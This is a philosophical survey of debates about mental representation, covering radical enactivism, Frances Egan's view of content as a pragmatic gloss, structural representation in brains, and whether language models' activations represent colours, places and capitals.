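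The experiment is good evidence that one memory can support another without language, but weaker evidence for content, because association alone might explain the result. Neumann's general argument has the same weakness, since a machine can sort coins by diameter without representing any of them as a coin. She also cites patients who can see an apple but not recognise it, and researchers who reconstructed videos from the brain activity of people watching them. The reconstructions show that brain activity carries detailed information about what someone sees, which is representation in the thin sense that Hutto and Myin already accept.

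Her point about changing goals is more promising, but it needs an argument that such changes require states with accuracy conditions. Matthen notes that even the sea hare, a simple invertebrate, can learn by conditioning. Either sea hares have content too, or some learning doesn't require it.

### How could content begin?

Hutto and Myin need to explain how animals whose minds lacked content came to make true and false statements. In *The Natural Origins of Content*, Hutto and Satne propose replacing the older project of naturalizing content with the project of explaining how it originated. Explaining content as a product of social practices risks circularity, because joining a social practice requires cognition, and cognition requires directedness. If directedness requires content, then content had to exist before the practices that were supposed to produce it. Hutto and Myin avoid the circle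 by denying that directedness requires content.

Thompson describes their account as having two steps. First, creatures respond to one another's attention and behaviour, which lets them imitate one another and learn socially. Then they develop public symbols and norms for using them, including the practice of making claims. Someone who makes a claim represents things as being a certain way regardless of what anyone says about them.

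Other philosophers object that this makes too sharp a break between human minds and animal ones. Hutto and Myin answer that there is a "kink" but no gap, because human minds could have evolved gradually from basic ones and still have a property that basic minds lack. In *From Deed to Word*, Moyal-Sharrock, who is sympathetic to enactivism, thinks they don't even need the kink, because practices involving content are just a further extension of action.

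Thompson complains that Hutto and Myin never explain how the social practices could arise without content, and that they offer only "a proposal for an account". The explanation matters because a norm of truth has to be more than a norm of agreement. Suppose adults correct a child who calls a cat a dog. This could establish a norm of saying what the group accepts, but a whole group can be wrong, as when people thought that whales were fish. Hutto and Myin say that claim-making practices involve representing things independently of what people say about them. That describes what the practices must achieve, but not how creatures without content could come to achieve it.

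This means that they haven't yet explained how sentences get their content, though they criticise teleosemanticists for failing to explain the same thing about perception. They may still be able to fill the gap.

### Is it only a change of label?

In a Brains Blog post called *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Salis suggests that Hutto and Myin have mostly renamed what other people call representations, and asks whether they would mind the word "schmepresentations". Salis compares their contentless signs to the symbols in Stich's syntactic theory, and also suspects that participants in the debate conflate two kinds of representation that the philosopher Huw Price distinguishes. One kind tracks the environment, while the other gets its status from its role in reasoning. If neuroscientists mean the first and Hutto and Myin deny only the second, they may disagree less than they seem to.

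Hutto and Myin insist that more is at stake. On some accounts, a brain computes only if it processes information in a way that doesn't depend on the physical medium carrying it. If brains are merely sensitive to information, they may not compute at all. That would be an important discovery about computation, but it wouldn't settle whether a brain's states can be inaccurate.

Another way to defend representation is to make it less demanding, by treating talk of representations as a convenient label that doesn't commit anyone to semantic properties that explain behaviour. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* replies that this removes the main reason for positing representations. If content does no explanatory work, a scientist can explain what an animal does without it, as radical enactivists have always said about basic minds. This reply is strong against someone who posits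 content only to explain behaviour, but weaker against Egan, who keeps content for other reasons.

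## Egan's view: content as a pragmatic gloss on computation

Frances Egan shares the enactivists' doubts about naturalistic theories of content. She thinks nobody has shown how causes, functions or shared structure could settle exactly what a state represents. Her response is to keep using content but leave it out of the scientific theory. Her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) makes three claims, which Egan summarises in her Brains Blog precis:

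1. Treating an inner state as a representation doesn't presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about.
2. A state doesn't have its content essentially. The very same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
3. People always ascribe content for practical purposes, to describe features of the mind that don't themselves involve content.

If she is right, philosophers who try to analyse the representation relation in causal or biological terms are analysing something that isn't there.

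### The two mappings

In Egan's adding machine, the realisation function sorts physical states into types. Many slightly different physical states can belong to one type, just as many differently shaped marks can be the numeral 2. The interpretation function assigns numbers to the types. If it assigns 2 to type *s*₁, 3 to *s*₂ and 5 to *s*₃, then being in *s*₁ and *s*₂ must cause the machine to go into *s*₃.

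The realisation function picks out the vehicles, which Egan considers real. They count as representations only because an interpretation assigns them contents, and without that interpretation, Egan says, they would be mere causal relays.

Ramsey might complain that Egan's account explains representation away. Egan replies that successful reductions often give that impression. Biochemists explain life in terms of molecules, and someone who expected to find a vital force among the molecules will think they have left life out. Egan also offers no general test for what counts as a representation, so she doesn't have to say whether the Watt governor contains one.

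### Smoothing and edges

Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, takes one of her main examples from David Marr's 1982 theory of vision. An early stage of the visual system receives the light intensity at each point of the retinal image. It blurs the image slightly to remove noise, and then measures how the intensity changes from place to place. The output is:

∇²(G ∗ I)

Here I is the intensity at each point and G is a bell-shaped Gaussian curve. G ∗ I is the image after averaging each point with its neighbours, giving nearer ones more weight. The Laplacian, ∇², adds the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions, so it measures how quickly the rate of change is changing.

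To see why this is useful, suppose that the intensities along a row of points, after blurring, are 10, 10, 14, 30, 46, 50 and 50. The differences between neighbours are 0, 4, 16, 16, 4 and 0, and the differences between those are 4, 12, 0, −12 and −4. This last series changes from positive to negative where the brightness rises most steeply. Such a point is called a zero-crossing, and Marr and Ellen Hildreth used zero-crossings to detect edges.

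Egan distinguishes two kinds of content. The mechanism's inputs and outputs have mathematical content, because they represent the numbers that go into and come out of the smoothing function. Vision scientists also say that its states represent light intensities, and that later states represent the edges of objects. Egan calls this cognitive content, because it is specific to the cognitive task the scientists want to explain.

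The mathematical description is useful because it puts the mechanism in a class that people already understand. In Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of reaching, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's to work out how the hand should move. A sailor could use the same subtraction to plot a course to buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

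Mathematical content belongs to what Egan calls the theory proper, which has these parts:

- the mathematical function that the mechanism computes
- the algorithm by which it computes the function
- the structures involved, the processes that operate on them, and ultimately the neurons that realise both
- an ecological component, consisting of general facts about the normal environment, including reliable correlations between inner structures and things outside

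The ecological component explains why computing this function helps an animal to see. On Earth, when sharp changes in intensity occur at the same place at several scales of blurring, they usually come from something physically significant, such as the boundary of an object. If light behaved very differently, the mechanism could compute the same function but be useless for vision. Egan thinks the theory proper fully explains the animal's success without the claim that any of the animal's states represents an edge.

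### Why edges stay outside the theory

Egan argues that cognitive content isn't essential to a computational mechanism. The smoothing mechanism would compute the same function in an ear, and she thinks it plausible that each of the senses has a mechanism of this kind. Scientists studying hearing would interpret its states as representing features of sound, and if it didn't help with any cognitive task, they might not give it a cognitive content at all. It would be the same computational mechanism in each case, so representing edges can't be part of what makes it that mechanism.

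Egan develops the point with an imaginary mechanism, Visua, whose states covary with edges. On another planet, where light behaves differently, the states of an identical mechanism covary with shadows, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there to see. A publisher wants one textbook for both planets, so the author says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", which include both edges and shadows. The book sells badly on Earth because readers need an appendix to find out how edgedows help anyone to see a table. *Edgedow* is as naturalistically respectable a content as *edge*, and the author prefers *edge* on Earth because readers there find it easier to use.

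These examples show that a mechanism's content can change with its surroundings, which many realists already believe. They don't show that content remains undetermined once the surroundings and the mechanism's use are fixed, and Egan relies on the frog example to argue for that.

Naturalistic theories disagree about what the frog's state represents, and Egan thinks scientists choose a content according to what they want to explain. *Fly* suits an explanation of the frog's place in its ecological niche, *frog food* an explanation of how the state helps the frog survive, and *small dark moving thing* an explanation of how its visual system works. A naturalistic theory of content can't appeal to these interests. In his replies about *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea answers Egan's charge that his theory relies on a pragmatic element he doesn't recognise.

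Egan thinks that what a state tracks and how the organism uses it narrow the choice of content but don't fully determine it. Scientists couldn't interpret the frog's state as representing the Dow Jones index, because the state doesn't track share prices. The frog must also use the state in a way that contributes to the capacity they want to explain.

### What the gloss does

The gloss connects the theory with what scientists set out to explain, and Egan calls cognitive content the "connective tissue" between the two. Scientists begin with a capacity described in terms of content, such as knowing where an object is, and end with a theory about smoothing functions and neurons. When they call one of the theory's structures a representation of an edge, they show how the theory bears on the original question.

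The gloss also lets scientists classify the mechanism's runs as correct or mistaken. In poor light, a shadow may trigger the structure that edges usually trigger. The mechanism still computes the smoothing function, but if scientists interpret the structure as representing an edge, it has misrepresented a shadow as an edge. The mistake is relative to the task of seeing what is where. The same is true in an Ames room, whose distorted shape misleads people about the space around them.

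Content also helps scientists and students keep track of what happens inside a system. The structure that Marr called an edge can result from a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance. A theorist who finds this list unwieldy may say instead that an earlier structure represents a discontinuity in the image. Content can also serve as a placeholder in an incomplete theory. A vision scientist may say that some structure in the brain represents edges before anyone knows what that structure is, and use the description to look for it.

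Egan is closer to radical enactivism than her vocabulary suggests. In a passage from her book that Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan says that computational theories explain how a creature's activity is directed at things around it, and that this directedness doesn't provide correctness conditions. Hutto and Myin say much the same about Ur-intentionality. But Egan thinks that scientists who dropped content altogether would have no way to show that they had explained seeing.

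### Fictions and thermometers

Fictionalists also think that talk of representation is useful without being literally true. Orlandi compares their view to treating subatomic particles as tiny planets. Egan (2018) attributes some of fictionalism's appeal to the idea that computational descriptions of the brain are only metaphors. She rejects that idea because she thinks the brain really has the causal organisation they describe.

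A fictionalist could accept this and say that only the contents are fictional. This view would differ fairly little from Egan's. The fictionalist thinks "this state represents a fly" is false because it describes a relation that doesn't exist. Egan thinks the scientist who says it isn't trying to describe such a relation, and that the interpretation can be a good one if the state tracks flies and *fly* suits the scientist's purposes.

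Egan illustrates this with a comparison to measurement. When someone says that a stone has a mass of seven grams, the number seven represents the mass on a measurement scale, but the stone has no interesting relation to the number. The scale works because masses and numbers share a structure. For example, a three-gram stone and a four-gram stone together balance a seven-gram stone. Not every property of the numbers carries over, though. A room at 20°C isn't twice as hot as a room at 10°C.

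In Egan's view, the numbers in a computational theory represent the brain's causal organisation much as numbers represent temperature. She extends the comparison to belief. The inner cause we pick out with "it is raining" needn't have words or grammar, just as temperature needn't have all the properties of numbers.

Orlandi finds the comparison illuminating but doubts that it works for beliefs. Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit is fairly arbitrary, but choosing which belief to ascribe is not. It also isn't clear what would count as a change of scale for beliefs. Translation may be one example, since "it is raining" and "es regnet" can pick out the same belief.

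The frog poses a more serious difficulty. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if its internal state represents *frog food*, but not if it represents *small dark moving thing*. Switching between Celsius and Fahrenheit, by contrast, never changes which of two rooms is warmer. Egan can reply that, apart from a gloss, there is no fact about whether the frog has made a mistake. But the comparison with thermometers doesn't support that reply, because different scales are ways of reporting the same facts.

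### Does indeterminacy mean that there is no content?

*Defending Representation Realism* (Ramsey 2021) argues that deflationist views either misdescribe scientific practice or collapse into realism or eliminativism. Orlandi agrees with Ramsey that Egan's argument from indeterminacy fails. Even if nobody can say exactly what the frog's state represents, it may still represent something, and its content needn't depend entirely on our interests. Some interpretations are better than others because of how the mechanism works and the system and environment it works in.

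Egan can accept the last point, since she thinks the same facts rule out the Dow Jones index, but she denies that they are enough to determine a content. A realist could respond that the frog's state has a less specific content than any of the usual candidates. The state might be definitely wrong when a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand, but neither definitely right nor definitely wrong when a frog snaps at a pellet. This response would give up Egan's requirement that contents be determinate, but some states would still count as mistaken regardless of a theorist's purposes. Her argument seems to need the stronger claim that natural facts don't settle even the clear cases.

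Orlandi also thinks Egan's argument from hearing begs the question. Even if the same smoothing function occurs in the ear, it doesn't follow that the states are of the same kind. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and what kind of instrument it is may depend on what it measures.

Egan would answer that a property is essential only relative to a way of classifying things, and that computational theories classify mechanisms by the functions they compute. For example, an engineer who wants to know how the barometer's metal capsule responds to pressure can ignore what people use the barometer for, but a pilot can't. The argument from hearing therefore shows that cognitive content isn't essential to computational kinds. It doesn't settle whether the sciences of the mind also need kinds that depend on content.

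### Does computation depend on content?

In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir asks whether scientists can say what a system computes without mentioning cognitive content. He describes an electrical gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high if at least one input is high, and low otherwise. The gate computes OR if high voltage means "true", but it computes AND if low voltage means "true", since the output is low only when both inputs are.

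Shagrir connects the gate to a robotic arm with a pressure sensor on each side of its grasping surface. In the first arrangement, pressure produces a high voltage, and the arm moves if either sensor detects pressure. In the second, pressure produces a low voltage, and the arm moves only if both sensors detect it. Although the gate is the same, he thinks OR explains the arm's movement in the first arrangement, while AND explains it in the second, because the voltages represent different things. But if cognitive content determines what a system computes and is only a gloss, then computation is partly a gloss too.

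In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference between the arrangements is causal. The arrangements supply the gate with different voltages, and the gate's structure determines how it responds. Once scientists know this, they don't need to ask what the voltages represent.

This seems right about the arm's movement, but less so about why the gate computes AND in the second arrangement. The same wiring can also be described as computing OR, since the arm stays still if there is no pressure on the left or no pressure on the right. AND may be more natural because people care more about when the arm moves than about when it stays still, but that would be a pragmatic reason for choosing a mathematical content.

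Facchin raises a similar objection in *Troubles with mathematical contents*. He imagines a machine that adds numbers from 1 to 9. American presidents also come in a numbered order, so one could interpret the same states as presidents. The machine would then take Jackson and Harrison, the seventh and ninth presidents, and produce Lincoln, the sixteenth. Nothing in the machine makes its states represent numbers instead of presidents. Logic gates face a similar problem, and adding more machinery doesn't solve it, because one can swap "true" and "false" throughout the whole system.

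Facchin argues that this is a serious problem for Egan because she puts mathematical content in the theory proper. She can keep cognitive content outside the theory, so pragmatic interests can help determine it without causing trouble. But if mathematical content also depends on such interests, the theory no longer meets the naturalistic constraint. He adds that her account looks circular, since a system seems to compute because it represents numbers, and to represent numbers because of what it computes. He also uses adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a classifier, to argue that some explanations need cognitive content.

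According to Shagrir, Egan's book dismisses deviant interpretations as unexplanatory, because the purpose of mathematical content is to describe the causal organisation behind a capacity. In her precis, Egan says there is little point in asking whether a structure "really" represents a particular vector. The comparison with measurement supports her. If numbers are just a convenient way to describe a pattern of causes, there need not be a natural relation between each state and its number, just as there need not be one between a stone and the number seven. The charge of circularity also loses its force, because the pattern of causes exists before anyone assigns numbers to it.

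But this reply makes mathematical content more like cognitive content than the division between theory and gloss suggests. Egan already conceded in 2014 that even mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, since it reflects scientists' preference for functions they understand. Orlandi wonders whether mathematical content should be called content at all. Egan could probably drop the word "content" here, because her realism requires only that the causal organisation be real.

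### Finding the vehicles

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, doubt that scientists can identify even the vehicles without using content. A neuroscientist looks for activity that correlates with some variable, such as the onset of a cue, and provisionally takes it to represent that variable. Further experiments may then lead her to decide that the timing of a cell's spikes matters more than their rate, or that the vehicle is a population of cells instead of a single one. Mace and Roskies think it arbitrary to exclude content from the theory when it plays such a large part in this process. They suspect that Egan's view will collapse into pragmatism about both vehicles and content, or into realism about both.

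In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that Mace and Roskies confuse content with the variables that help to determine it. On her view, the correlation between a cell's activity and a cue is an objective fact and belongs in the theory proper. She agrees that a provisional content may help researchers find the vehicle, but denies that this makes the content essential to the vehicle. She also gives a reason for separating the theory from the gloss that is independent of any wish to avoid the problem of naturalizing content. Scientists want their theories to hold in other environments, including ones where the gloss that helped develop them wouldn't apply.

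Egan's distinction between a variable and a content is persuasive, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about vehicles, because the rate and the timing of a cell's spikes may both correlate with the cue. To decide which is the vehicle without relying on content, researchers could change the timing while keeping the rate constant, and see whether the animal's behaviour changed. Her realism depends on such experiments being able, at least in principle, to identify the vehicles.

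Another Brains Blog post, *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, argues that realism about vehicles fails because Marr's formula is idealised, allowing for infinite precision and ignoring randomness. This objection seems weaker, since planets are real even though astronomers often treat them as points. Even so, a formula's approximate fit to the brain's activity isn't enough to show that the brain divides its states into the types the formula requires.

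Wolfgang, a commenter on Egan's precis, raises a related doubt about the ecological component. An inner state correlates with many things, and he asks how a scientist can choose the relevant correlations without already interpreting the state. Egan replies that the scientist starts with the capacity to be explained and looks for features of the environment that correlate with its successful exercise. Wolfgang answers that this concedes his point, because even calling something a "prey-catching mechanism" is an interpretation. He says that if pragmatic interests determine which correlations are relevant, they affect the theory as much as they affect the gloss.

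Egan accepts that scientists describe the capacity in terms of content, but says it doesn't follow that their explanation must mention content. This seems correct, since someone might study rainbows because they are beautiful and explain them without mentioning beauty. Scientists' interests also lead them to study the correlation between the frog's state and flies, but that correlation would exist even if nobody studied it. On Egan's view, the frog's mistake about the pellet would not exist without those interests.

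### Whose purposes?

Chirimuuta raises a different objection to Egan's view, drawing on the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's contrast between the scientific image of the world and the manifest image, in which people understand themselves as thinking and acting for reasons. She argues that if scientific explanations may mention only causes, the absence of content from them is not a discovery and gives no reason to doubt that thoughts have content. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan says that her account does justice to both images and that she rejects a philosophical mixture of the two.

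That reply is harder to accept when the content belongs to people's own thoughts. Egan says that mental states have accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss, and that someone's purposes help determine the gloss. But purposes are mental states with content too. If they have their content only relative to a further gloss, it seems that someone else must have a purpose in adopting that gloss.

Egan's account of belief suggests a way to stop the regress. A scientist's interest in how frogs feed is an inner cause that we can identify with a sentence, and it affects her choice of gloss whether or not anyone describes it. Such causes therefore don't depend on an interpreter, though their accuracy conditions still do. If a castaway thinks that a ship is coming, her thought causes her to light a fire even if nobody interprets it, but on Egan's view the thought is right or wrong only relative to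 a description that someone, perhaps the castaway herself, adopts for some purpose.

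## The realist answer from structural representation

Realists about content hold that at least some inner states are right or wrong whether or not anyone describes them. Their favourite candidate is the kind of structure Ramsey exempted from his scepticism, like the groove in Car B. Other philosophers have since tried to say exactly what such structures are and to show that brains contain them.

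### Four landmarks

A hypothetical animal lives in a burrow and drinks at a pond. One path to the pond goes past a log, 3 metres from the burrow and 4 from the pond. The other goes past a rock, 5 metres from each. The animal's brain has one cell for each landmark, and a signal takes one millisecond to pass between two cells for every metre of path between their landmarks. When the animal is thirsty, the pond cell fires, and signals spread through the log cell and the rock cell to the burrow cell. The animal heads for the log or the rock, depending on which one's cell gets a signal to the burrow cell first. The signal takes 7 milliseconds through the log cell and 10 through the rock cell, so the animal goes past the log.

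The cells are structurally similar to the landmarks. This means that we can pair parts of one thing with parts of another so that a relation among the first parts preserves a relation among the second. If *f* pairs each cell with its landmark, then for any two connected cells *a* and *b*:

delay(*a*, *b*) = *n* milliseconds → path(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) = *n* metres

The two relations can be of different kinds. Here delays correspond to lengths, and it doesn't matter where in the brain the cells are.

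Suppose the delay between the log cell and the pond cell is 8 milliseconds instead of 4. The signal through the log cell then takes 11 milliseconds, so the animal turns towards the rock and walks 10 metres instead of 7. It goes wrong only between the burrow and the pond. To get from the log to the rock, it still correctly goes by the burrow, which is 8 metres, rather than by the pond, which is 9. Anyone who knew about the faulty delay could have predicted this one wrong turn.

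### Similarity as a cause of success

Paweł Gładziejewski proposed four conditions for a structural representation, which Facchin, in *Neural Representations Unobserved*, presents as the standard analysis. The structure must be similar to its target, and that similarity must guide the system's actions towards the target, so that a better match makes success more likely. The structure must be able to guide action even when the target isn't affecting it, as when someone in Buenos Aires uses a map to plan a visit to Tokyo. Finally, the system must be able to detect errors. Facchin thinks any sufficiently complex system that meets the guidance condition will also meet this one, because repeated failure is a sign that the structure doesn't match its target.

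Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, argue that similarity causes success. They worry that the weaker claim that similarity helps to explain success would still let Egan treat the representation as a gloss. They rely on James Woodward's theory of causation, on which X causes Y if and only if, in some background circumstances, an intervention that changed X alone would change Y. Here X is how closely the structure matches its target, and Y is how well the system performs. They predict that distorting a rat's inner map of a familiar maze would make the rat worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion. They add that more similarity helps only up to a point, since an extremely detailed map is slow to use.

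Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the map's structure affects what the animal does but doesn't by itself determine whether it succeeds. This is their answer to the objection that the similarity changes only when the map or the maze does, so the map's own structure could produce all the effects credited to the similarity. Suppose a tree falls and lengthens the path from the log to the pond to 8 metres. The animal with the faulty delay still turns towards the rock, but that is now the shorter way. Its brain and behaviour are the same as before, and only the match between the map and the maze has changed.

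This seems to me a good reply, but it supports realism less than it might appear to. The fallen tree changed how well the delay matched the path, but not what the delay represents, if it represents anything. So Gładziejewski and Miłkowski show the causal relevance of something closer to accuracy than to content. Egan could include the match among the environmental facts in her theory proper and still say that calling a mismatch an error is a gloss. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski would answer that the animal's navigation mechanism has a function, as a heart does, and that a mismatch makes it fail at that function whatever a theorist's interests are. Their realism therefore depends on an account of function as well as on similarity.

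### Maps and thermostats

A thermostat's metal strip bends further as the room gets warmer, so its possible shapes are structurally similar to the possible temperatures. Morgan argued in 2014 that structural representations are therefore no different from receptors. If so, Ramsey's objection to receptors also applies to structural representations.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the thermostat doesn't depend on the similarity. It would still work if the strip's shape at 33°C were closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C, as long as each shape switched the furnace correctly. But the relations among the animal's delays determine which way the animal goes.

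They also think a map makes its user less dependent on the immediate surroundings than a detector does. Someone who knows to turn left at the church is reacting to the city, while someone following satellite navigation relies partly on what the device has stored and could have used it to plan the trip the day before. This makes structural representations well suited to the problems Clark and Toribio call "representation-hungry" when those problems involve absent things.

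### Place cells that run ahead of the rat

The "cognitive map" in a rat's hippocampus depends on place cells, each of which fires most when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite one another, so the pattern of connections among the cells matches the layout of the places. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this match to find the shortest way to a goal.

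Place cells also fire in sequence when the rat isn't moving along the corresponding path, including during sleep. In 2013 Brad Pfeiffer and David Foster recorded from up to 250 hippocampal cells at once while rats searched for food in a two-metre-square arena with 36 wells. On every other trial the food was in a well whose location the rat had learned. Before the rat set off for that well, its cells often fired in a brief sequence corresponding to a path from its current location to the well. These sequences predicted the route the rat then took, even when it hadn't gone from that starting point to that goal before.

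A detector that reacts only to the rat's present location couldn't do this, so the experiment is good evidence that place cells can operate when the rat is not in the places they correspond to. It is weaker evidence that the sequences guide the rat, because another process might produce both the sequence and the route. To rule this out, researchers would have to change the sequence or the map and see whether the rat went wrong in the way they would expect from that change, as in the experiment that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski imagine.

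### Too many similarities

Structural similarity is easy to find. Shea imagines that a person's neurons differ slightly in colour, and that some mapping pairs their shades with things around the person. The shades still wouldn't represent anything, since nothing in the brain responds to them. Similarity is also symmetric, so a town resembles its map as much as the map resembles the town, yet the town doesn't represent the map. Realists answer both points by appealing to use. The brain doesn't use the shades of its neurons, and an animal doesn't use the paths around it to find its way around its own brain.

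Appealing to use also helps with the problem that one structure can match many targets. Another garden a thousand miles away might have a burrow, a log, a rock and a pond at the same distances, but the animal doesn't walk there. Facchin objects that an animal's present surroundings can't determine what its map represents when it uses the map offline. A realist could appeal to the animal's past instead, since the animal acquired these delays by walking these paths and has kept them because they led it to this pond.

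But the past won't fully determine what the delays represent. A longer path usually takes more time and energy, so the delays match distance, time and energy. If mud makes the shorter path by the log slower than the path by the rock, an animal that goes past the log is right about distance and wrong about time. This is the problem of the frog and the pellet again, and similarity doesn't solve it, because the three usually share the same structure. The realist can still say that the faulty delay of 8 milliseconds was a mistake, since in normal conditions it is wrong on all three interpretations.

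### Facchin's search for structural representations

Piccinini and Thompson (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, claim that neural representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them. Facchin argues that nobody has observed a structural representation. If structural representations are parts of the brain's mechanisms, he says, we should be able to find physical structures that meet Gładziejewski's conditions.

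He first considers the activity of single neurons, which does not obviously divide into parts that correspond to parts of a target. No neuroscientist claims, for instance, that the first spike in a burst represents the left end of a bar.

Some brain areas look more promising because their layout mirrors something else. In the area that handles touch, for example, neighbouring neurons mostly respond to neighbouring parts of the body. Facchin doubts that the brain uses this layout. He cites a 2016 experiment by Hartmann and colleagues, who connected infrared sensors to this area in rats. The connections matched the layout in some rats, so that the front sensor fed the part for the head, but not in others. All the rats eventually became good at distinguishing infrared lights, although those with mismatched connections took longer. Facchin acknowledges that the experiment changed which neurons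 received which signals, not just the layout. The results still suggest that one can't infer from a striking resemblance that the brain uses it.

The hippocampus is a harder case for him, because the relevant relation there is how cells activate one another, not where they are. He objects that place cells also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events, so they don't correspond one-to-one with places. A map can use one dot for both Paris and Rome, but it is no longer a map if nearly every dot stands for more than one thing.

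This seems too quick. If the log cell in the example also fired at the smell of a fox, the delays would still match the paths, and the animal would still reach the pond as long as the smell didn't interfere with its choice of route. Facchin is right that researchers can't ignore the inconvenient responses, since they discover the map by recording what cells respond to. But we can't tell from a list of those responses how much they disturb the match the rat relies on.

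Facchin also considers activation spaces, the map-like spaces of activity patterns that Churchland described. He objects that a group of neurons can have only one pattern at a time, so the patterns never exist together and can't be parts of one physical structure. He thinks the same objection excludes inner simulations, whose steps follow one another. It would presumably also exclude place-cell sequences.

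The connections among place cells, however, exist all at once. Facchin rejects connections too, arguing that each one helps store many different contents. Whether this prevents the hippocampus from having a usable map again depends on how that region works. He also largely sets aside activity the brain generates by itself, because he thinks researchers can't yet link it to targets. But Pfeiffer and Foster could link each sequence to a path, since they knew where the same cells fired while the rat was moving. His survey therefore leaves out some of the best evidence against his view.

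### Correspondences in language models

The objection about activation spaces applies more directly to language models, because the correspondences researchers have found in them hold among activations produced by different prompts. Shea defines a structural representation as a collection of representations, so the activations need not exist at the same time. Facchin answers that a collection is an abstract object and can't be part of a mechanism. But each activation is concrete, and a realist needs the model's processing to depend on the relations among them.

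Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, considers what it would take for a model that handles only text to represent anything other than text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that such a model is like a clever octopus that intercepts messages between two stranded English speakers. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, and can eventually take over one side of the conversation. But it has never encountered a coconut, and they think it has no way to connect the word "coconut" with coconuts.

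Structural similarity seems to offer a way round this, since a structure can match things it has never been in contact with. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that colour words produce activations in three language models that are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, in that words for similar-looking colours tend to have activations close together. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from models' activations, and found that activity along certain directions followed the order of the events in time.

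Williams argues that these findings don't show that the models represent colours, places or dates. The match could be a coincidence, or the model might rely on a match with patterns in language, which themselves resemble the world. If people use "turquoise" and "navy" in similar contexts, a model that has learned only how people use those words will arrange them roughly as someone who had seen the colours might.

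### What would count as use

Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing is sensitive to these relations. A study by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that it sometimes is. When a model was answering a question about the capital of Poland, adding a particular vector to its activations changed its provisional answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model was processing other countries often produced the right capital, such as "Beijing" for China, but had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams thinks the model may be computing the offset from France to Paris and applying it to Poland, but calls this speculative.

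He also asks whether the model succeeds at its task because of the match with the world. That depends on what the task is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" is now a false answer, but it is still the most likely next word. Williams argues that training determines the task. Pretraining, the first stage, rewards a model for predicting text, so "Warsaw" is a success. Many models are then trained further on people's ratings of their answers for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Williams thinks this can give a model the task of answering truthfully, which would make "Warsaw" a failure.

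The second part seems less secure. Raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would reward "Warsaw" too, so the training might instead give the model the task of producing answers raters approve of. A realist would have to explain why the standard is truth rather than approval.

A model trained only to predict text might still represent the world as a step towards its predictions. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for example, it could start from the true capitals and alter some of them. Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model does something like this. Researchers would adjust its activations to fit the real relations between countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to fit the patterns in which people mention countries and cities together. They would then see which change improved performance more. The comparison is possible only where the two structures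 differ, as they do if people mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra.

Yida Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then moved the activations towards or away from those the probes associated with each city's true location. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming a city's country, while moving them closer helped slightly. The models therefore seem to use whatever the researchers changed. But Williams points out that both models had learned only to predict text, while the researchers scored their answers for truth instead of probability. The researchers also didn't test a structure based on patterns in language, so the experiment doesn't settle whether the models relied on a match with the world or with the way people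 write about it.

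## Does content explain why behaviour succeeds or fails?

When researchers shift a language model's activations away from a city's true location and the model then names the wrong country, one explanation is that it misrepresents where the city is. Realists about content think many explanations like this are true. On their view, correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Deflationists accept that the successes and failures are real but think we can explain them without content, which is their main disagreement with realists.

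### Truth and success

In 1927 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested that a belief that *p* might be any set of actions whose usefulness depends on *p*. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in 1990 as "success semantics". On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever condition guarantees the success of the actions the belief causes. Suppose Anna wants a beer, and one of her beliefs causes her to go to the fridge. Her trip succeeds if there is beer in the fridge, so on this theory she believes that there is beer in the fridge.

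Success here means getting what Anna wants, so the theory has to explain what her desires are about. The theory also risks making the realist's explanation empty. If "her belief was true" only means that the condition for success held, saying that she succeeded because her belief was true explains little. A realist needs a connection between Anna's inner state and the beer that consists in more than the trip's success.

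Dretske looked for this connection in learning. As Rupert explains, Dretske distinguished the cause that triggers a movement from the cause that structures the process behind it. Suppose a farmer's cow-state makes her fetch a milking stool. The state's physical properties trigger the movement. But the state leads her to fetch a stool rather than a saddle because, while she was learning, fetching the stool was useful when there was a cow. For Dretske, content explains why the farmer has this connection between state and movement, even though content doesn't trigger the movement itself.

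### Shea's account

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory extends this approach beyond learning and beyond beliefs. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, quotes its main definitions. The theory starts with what a system does, which Shea calls its task functions. An outcome is a task function of an organism if it meets two conditions:

- The organism produces the outcome robustly, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions.
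- Some process has stabilised the outcome. Producing it may have helped the organism's ancestors to reproduce, helped the organism itself to survive, or led it to learn the behaviour.

For artefacts, intentional design can take the place of the second condition.

The system also needs internal states that stand in a relation it can exploit, either a correlation with something outside the system or a structural correspondence like a map's. It must process these states according to an algorithm, and the processing must help it perform the task.

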